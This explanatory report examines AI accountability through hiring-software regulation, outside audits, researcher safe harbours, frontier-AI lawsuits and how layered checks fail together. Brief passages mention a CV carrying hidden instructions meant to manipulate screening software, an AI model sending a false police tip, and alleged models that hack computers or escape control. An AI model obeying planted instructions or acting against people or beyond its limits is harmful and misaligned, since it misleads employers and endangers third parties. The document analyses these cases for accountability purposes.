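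She also needs an authority to complain to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in mid-2026 that only five member states had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, and three more had done so provisionally. The vendor can complain separately if the laboratory withholds documents, because Article 89 lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain about its developer.

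### What she can do in Colorado

If Colorado's new law survives xAI's challenge, the explanation and human review it provides for may come too late to help a rejected job applicant. The employer has 30 days to explain the rejection and could fill the job in that time. A reviewer might then agree that the applicant's score was wrong but have no vacancy left to offer.

To sue for sex discrimination under federal law, she must first file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, generally within 300 days in Colorado. The agency is unlikely to take up her case, because in September 2025 it decided to close its pending charges about practices that appear neutral but disadvantage one group. That is the usual complaint about hiring software. She can still go to court herself.

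The lawsuit against Workday shows that people can challenge an AI system in court without access to the software. Derek Mobley said that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. One rejection, he said, arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and he inferred that no person had read his application. In 2024 the judge let him sue Workday itself, as an agent of the employers that used its platform. Mobley has not yet proved discrimination, but the ruling allowed him to seek evidence that Workday held.

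### Public registers

People could use a register of AI systems to learn about software before it rejects them. The EU will have a public database in which vendors must register high-risk products. Public bodies must also register their use of such products, but private employers need not. Someone applying for a job at the city council could therefore look up the software it uses, while someone applying to a private company could find the vendor's product but not learn whether the company uses it. Entries about policing and migration will not be public.

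Regulators can use the database to look for vendors that have wrongly classified their products as low-risk. If a vendor has not registered a high-risk product and does not correct this, regulators can take the product off the market.

A public register is useful only if agencies fill it in properly. Britain made its register of algorithms compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. That November, *The Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since it became compulsory. The government published a batch of records the following month.

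### Audits without the company's consent

An outsider can audit a system without permission by sending it test cases and comparing the results. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and excluded Black, Hispanic and Asian American users from seeing it. Facebook approved the advertisement. Civil rights groups sued, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to remove many targeting options from advertisements for housing, jobs and credit.

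*Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, is probably the best-known audit of this kind. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. They then ran the photographs through Microsoft, IBM and Face++ products that classify faces as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

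In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products with the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives the results for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Error rate in the first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
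| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released better versions within months, while Amazon and Kairos, which only the second audit tested, had high error rates. This suggests that publicity made a difference, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they might have been improving too. Using the same photographs in both audits made the comparison fair, but a company could have improved its results by tuning its product to those photographs.

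Companies later went beyond improving accuracy. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product, a pause it later extended indefinitely. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex. The audits contributed to the debate, but no one can separate their effect from that of the protests.

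The CV-screening product would be harder to audit this way because the vendor sells it only to employers. A researcher would have to send invented applications to real jobs and would see only who got an interview. The researcher would need about 700 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 40% and 30% at a standard significance level. Recruiters would waste time on some of these applications, and the results could not separate the software's bias from the recruiters' own.

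### Legal risk and safe harbours

Sending fake job applications usually breaks a website's terms of use. Researchers who wanted to test American job sites for discrimination feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2020 a federal judge found that merely breaking a site's terms would not violate the Act. That decision does not bind other courts, and a company can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on its platform.

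Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but a test for bias may not count as security research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted the law to cover such tests explicitly. That month, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control of accounts rather than copyright law.

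Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary safe harbours in 2024. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts, and an independent party such as a university could help decide who qualifies. The second promise matters because most researchers will never be sued, but a suspension can end a project in a day. Both safe harbours depend on the company's goodwill, so a law would protect researchers better.

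The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers rights to certain data from the largest online platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. These rights do not cover vendors of hiring software.

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the Stanford workshop that it was unclear whom to notify when a flaw in a model affects every company using it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form, developer disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to everyone affected. If a researcher found that the laboratory's model marked down applicants with career gaps, the centre could alert all the vendors that had built hiring products on it. But a central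 store of unfixed flaws would attract criminals, so it would need strong security and rules on when to publish.

### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and to stop AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

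The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts prohibit business practices that break other laws. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an association could meet this test by showing that it had spent staff time countering a practice. The ruling should help campaign groups.

*Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges five unlawful practices: letting AI improve itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack others' computers, or that can escape control. The hacking claim looks strongest because hacking is already illegal, although the nonprofits would have to show that a developer is responsible for what its model did. It is much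 less clear which existing law forbids developing superintelligence, and a judge would struggle to define a "more capable" system.

The opening of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on press reports and the companies' own words. It cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Disclosure gave outsiders something to act on, but companies may decide to say less as a result. The court had not ruled by mid-November. The groups that sued could obtain internal documents if the case gets far enough, even if they lose.

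Other members of the public oppose slowing AI development. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They say the agreement to slow development illegally restrains competition. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged restraint as a potential harm to paid subscribers.

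### Should users share accountability?

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that users should share responsibility for what AI systems do. Users' instructions help shape a language model's output, and some users deliberately bypass its safeguards to run scams or cyberattacks. Because developers cannot prevent all such misuse, Percy and d'Avila Garcez want companies to enforce usage rules, with warnings, time-outs and, in some cases, legal responsibility for users who break them.

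A developer could use this argument to blame people who have far less power than it does. Percy and d'Avila Garcez deny that they want to shift blame away from developers, and one of their own examples illustrates the danger well. A therapist who must take over when one of several chatbots produces an alarming answer would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. So would the recruiter with one afternoon for 300 CVs, who is a user but has not misused anything.

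Misuse involves a choice by the user. An applicant who hides white text in her CV telling the software to rank her first knows what she is doing and could easily not do it, so the employer can fairly reject her. The vendor should still answer for a product that follows hidden instructions, since it could fix the fault once for all its customers. Percy and d'Avila Garcez themselves call such workarounds foreseeable, which is a reason to expect more of developers as well as users. They rely on argument and an invented scenario, so they do not show how much harm stricter rules for users would prevent.

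Another suggestion is to hold sufficiently autonomous AI agents accountable in much the same way as other users. This seems premature, because an agent has no money to pay compensation, and the company that deployed it would have one more party to blame.

Stricter enforcement against users could also hamper outside audits. A researcher testing whether a model will help with a scam looks much like a scammer to a monitoring system. A company that automatically suspends both will lose some of the people most likely to report flaws to it.

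## How assessments, audits and certificates fit together

When a researcher or a rejected applicant finds a flaw in the CV-screening product, the vendor should fix it and then ask why its own checks missed it. The cause may be several checks earlier, because each check relies on the ones before it.

### How each check feeds the next

Suppose the vendor does everything well. Before launch, it lists in its impact assessment the risk that the product marks down applicants with career breaks, predicts that this will hurt women most, and plans a safeguard, which is to instruct the model to ignore breaks. The internal auditors test whether the instruction works, using matched CVs with and without a break. An external auditor then tests the vendor's claim that breaks no longer matter, using its own CVs and, if it can get them, real results from employers. A certifier compares the findings with a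 standard and issues a certificate that 200 customers can use. After launch, complaints and incident reports reveal what everyone missed, perhaps that the product now ignores breaks but marks down part-time work, which affects women in much the same way. The vendor adds part-time work to its assessment, and the checks start again.

If the vendor skips the impact assessment, its auditors will probably test whatever is easiest to measure. New York City's median measure has a similar weakness, since it can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Without an internal audit, the external auditor uses its few weeks on faults that staff could have found.

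Without an external audit, buyers can rely only on the vendor's own claims. The forum post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* cites the Enron scandal and a drug that stayed on the market for years and was linked to an estimated tens of thousands of excess deaths. It argues that in such cases people inside the company faced pressure to avoid findings that would be expensive to act on.

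A missing certificate does the least damage because customers can still read the audit report, though small businesses probably won't. Missing incident reports do the longest-lasting damage. Without them, the list of risks never grows, so a fault that the first assessment overlooked can go undetected in every later check.

Even a full set of checks achieves nothing if nobody acts on the findings. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Miranda Bogen, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, is now at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties group. She argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe and wants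 audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

The order matters for lawmakers too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework on frontier AI, though it looks like a list of duties, is "a sequence with unstated prerequisites", and that this affects its most important requirements, including evaluations and outside audits. Goodman, by contrast, told policymakers to feel free to consider NTIA's recommendations independently of one another. That advice is sensible for starting work, because early audits can show what a standard needs to cover. But lawmakers who require audits before there are standards should expect those audits to be weak.

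Frontier developers follow a similar order internally. The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages, in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outside assessors can contribute to both. An assessor who joins only for the second stage has to accept the company's view of which dangers need safeguards.

### The hiring case in three places

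Suppose the product passes 40% of men and 30% of women because it marks down career breaks. The table shows who has to check what in the EU, New York City and Illinois if the employer is a private company.

| Party | EU, from December 2027 | New York City | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Outside evaluators test its riskiest models for systemic risks, if it has signed the code of practice | No outside audit; from 2027, state law requires incident reports | From 2028, an independent auditor checks its safety practices every year |
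| Vendor | It assesses its own product | It has no duty to test, though the employer's auditor may need its data | It has no duty to test |
| Employer | It assesses the privacy risks and monitors the product in use | An independent auditor calculates impact ratios every year, if the law covers the tool | It has no duty to test, but it must not use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect |
| Applicant | She can request an explanation and complain to an authority | She gets a notice and can look up the ratios | She gets a notice and can complain of discrimination |

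In the EU, the vendor has to look for the fault itself. Nobody outside the company checks the product before it is sold, and there is no harmonised standard yet for bias tests. If the vendor misses the fault, the employer may find it later by counting who gets through, or a trade union may collect enough rejections to complain. The authority can then order the vendor to correct the product, which would help applicants to all 200 employers.

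In New York City, an auditor reports the gap as an impact ratio of 0.75 if the employer thinks the law covers its tool. The city is the only one of the three places that requires an outsider to measure the gap. But CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

Illinois has separate laws for employers that use AI and labs that develop it. The employer law, HB 3773, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics (Inside Privacy, *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment*). Employers must also give notice that they use AI. The law did not specify what the notice must contain, so the state proposed rules in May 2026 (Illinois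 Department of Human Rights, *Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026).

Illinois's HB 3773 prohibits discriminatory effects but does not prescribe any steps to prevent them, as Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* points out. Employers don't have to measure these effects, so one that has never counted its pass rates could be breaking the law without knowing it, and the rejected applicant would not know either. New York City's audit law does require the measurement, though it sets no limit on the disparity. An employer that hires in both places could use its New York audit to check whether it is complying in Illinois.

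The audit of the laboratory under SB 315, the Illinois law on frontier developers, will not fill this gap. Suppose the auditor finds in 2028 that the laboratory has followed its safety framework. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, so the auditor had no reason to compare men's and women's CVs. Nor could the auditor have tested the vendor's scoring rule, because the laboratory doesn't have it. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that its product uses "an independently audited model", but the audit would not show whether the product treats women fairly.

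Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers may take a favourable report for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside the audit's scope. Loose vocabulary makes this mistake easier. Bogen (2025) writes in *Assessing AI* that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the words risk losing their meaning.

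### Does assurance add up along the chain?

Percy and d'Avila Garcez argue that accountability for AI systems can be "composable", meaning that each party in the supply chain answers for its own contribution and passes assurance to the next party through documents, certificates and contracts. A laboratory would publish its model's test results, a vendor would rely on them in its contract, and independent auditors would check the claims at each stage. They expect this to work even where no law requires it, because large buyers can demand it.

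One invented example is a system that a public agency buys to find security threats in public messages. Staff gradually start using it to monitor the whole population, and some find prompts that make it guess people's political views. The company whose platform supplies the model notices the unusual pattern of use. The model's developer has already documented how the model handles such guesses, and the firm that assembled the system sees that the agency is no longer using it as intended. Each company can then act on its own part of the problem.

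The story goes well partly because the companies notice the right things and somebody combines the signals. Percy and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that their approach needs institutions that can do this, credible standard tests, enough shared information and compatible incentives. Otherwise, they warn, private checks may become "fragmented, performative, or captured by dominant actors". The hiring case lacks most of these conditions. There is no agreed test for bias, the laboratory tells the vendor little, and nobody collects results from all 200 employers.

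Four months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had warned that safe components can form an unsafe whole. Suppose the employer in the hiring case buys a second product, from another vendor, to score video interviews. The CV product passes 40% of men and 34% of women, an impact ratio of 0.85. The interview product passes 50% of the men who reach it and 42.5% of the women, also a ratio of 0.85. Both products meet the four-fifths rule. But 20% of all male applicants pass both stages and only 14.45% of female applicants do, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.72. The employer's hiring process would fall below the threshold even if both vendors' audit reports were accurate.

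Conversely, Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities or tendencies. For example, the laboratory's model might write warmer summaries of men's CVs, but this would do no harm in a product that used the model only to extract dates and job titles.

Assurances about separate parts can be combined when a claim about one part remains true whatever the other parts do. If the laboratory has shown that it did not train its model on stolen CVs, that remains true in every product built on the model. Limits on errors can also be combined. If one program garbles at most 1% of the CVs it reads, and another gives wrong scores to at most 2% of the CVs it receives, then at most 3% of applicants get a wrong score. This works only if both limits hold for the employer's real applicants. Percy and d'Avila Garcez are right about both kinds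 of claim.

Brundage and colleagues are right when the harm depends on how the parts interact, as it did with the two hiring products and with the hospital whose ward alarms relied on another vendor's recalibrated risk scores. Someone then has to test the whole system, and this should usually be whoever combined the parts, which for the hiring products is the employer. Multiplying the two ratios would have revealed the hiring problem, but only if the second auditor had measured people who had passed the first stage. The employer can more simply count who applied and who got through, then use the reports on each product to look for the cause.

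### Three checks with the same blind spot

Suppose, for illustration, that a large set of products contains 1,000 serious faults, and that an internal audit, an external audit and a certifier's check each miss 20% of them. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the faults, or 8.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 faults lie outside the scope of every check. Perhaps all three compare men with women and none covers disability. Each check still misses 200 faults, made up of those 100 and one in nine of the remaining 900. If these other misses are independent, 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 1.2 faults get past all three checks. Adding the 100 out-of-scope faults gives about 101, or 10.1%. That is nearly 13 times as many as before, although each check misses the same number of faults.

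A fourth check with the same scope would hardly help, since about 100 faults would still go undetected. If one of the three existing checks instead began to cover disability and found 80 of the 100 neglected faults, only about 21 would go undetected.

Checks can also fail together because they use the same evidence. Suppose the external auditor reuses the internal auditors' test CVs, and the certifier reads only the external auditor's report. All three might then miss the same 200 faults, and the second and third checks would add nothing. Nobody has measured how often real AI audits miss the same faults. A buyer with three favourable reports can at least compare them to find what nobody checked.

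### Three ways to combine the instruments

EU product regulation, American state laws on frontier models and the voluntary White House accord each combine the instruments differently.

| | EU product regulation | US state frontier laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk uses such as hiring | The most powerful models, mainly from large developers | Six companies that signed |
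| Who identifies the risks | The law lists the uses, and the vendor lists its product's risks | The law defines catastrophic risk, and the developer sets thresholds | The company |
| Outside check | None before sale for hiring software | Yearly audits in Illinois from 2028; no required audit in California or New York | An auditor that the company hires |
| Certificate or mark | CE mark | None | None |
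| Who receives incident reports | National authorities | State agencies | No outside body announced |
| Who can act on a bad result | Authorities, which can impose fines or order a recall | Mainly attorneys general, who can seek fines | The company and its board |
| When it starts | December 2027 for hiring software | 2026 in California; 2027 in New York and Illinois | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

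The EU's design includes most of the instruments and is the only one of the three that covers the CV-screening product. But the vendor assesses itself, so the authorities may find a fault only after applicants have missed out on jobs.

The Californian and New York laws cover a much narrower range of harm than the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues found that the state laws only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The EU code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, and partly covers the other harms.

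The accord has the weakest consequences of the three. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. Desai adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

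For now, companies that signed the accord face more pressure from older laws. According to Duball, a proposed class action accuses OpenAI of breaking a California computer-access law through the Hugging Face break-in and argues that the models' autonomy is no defence. The accord may still help Illinois by giving developers and their auditors about a year of practice before the first compulsory audits.

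### The case against more checks

Each new check costs money, and small companies find it hardest to pay. The same audit costs a vendor with ten customers 20 times as much per customer as it costs a vendor with 200. Desai, whose firm sells such services, warns that smaller companies may be unable to take part if assurance is too expensive. Customers might then buy from a large vendor because it could afford the audit, even if a small vendor's product was fairer.

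More checks can also make each checker less careful. The internal auditor may expect the external auditor to catch mistakes, and the employer may stop counting pass rates because the vendor has so many certificates. When somebody finds a fault, each can point to another's approval. Similar confusion between Anthropic and its testing supplier contributed to the Claude break-ins. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

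Percy and d'Avila Garcez reply that accountability can be "distributed but structured". Blame is much less diffuse when each party has its own duty than when several share a vague one. In the hiring case, the contract could require the vendor to test every update for differences between men and women and the employer to count pass rates every month. It could also name a manager who can switch the product off. If the gap came back, the records would show who had not done their part. But the contract would also have to make someone responsible for the whole hiring process, or nobody would notice when two products that were acceptable separately produced an unacceptable result together.

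Companies can reduce the cost by combining checks. Desai describes a new service that the AI Underwriting Company offers jointly with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, a common audit of how a company protects its customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A vendor gets both its procedures and its product checked, and the quarterly tests may catch changes that a yearly audit would miss.

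The critics are right that a fourth audit finds almost nothing new if it misses the same problems as the first three, but their argument is much weaker against a check that covers something new or uses different evidence. Counting who applied and who got through takes an employer a few hours and can reveal a fault that came from the laboratory, the vendor or the employer. A shop with 50 applicants a year could detect only a very large gap this way, so the vendor would need to combine the counts from all its customers.
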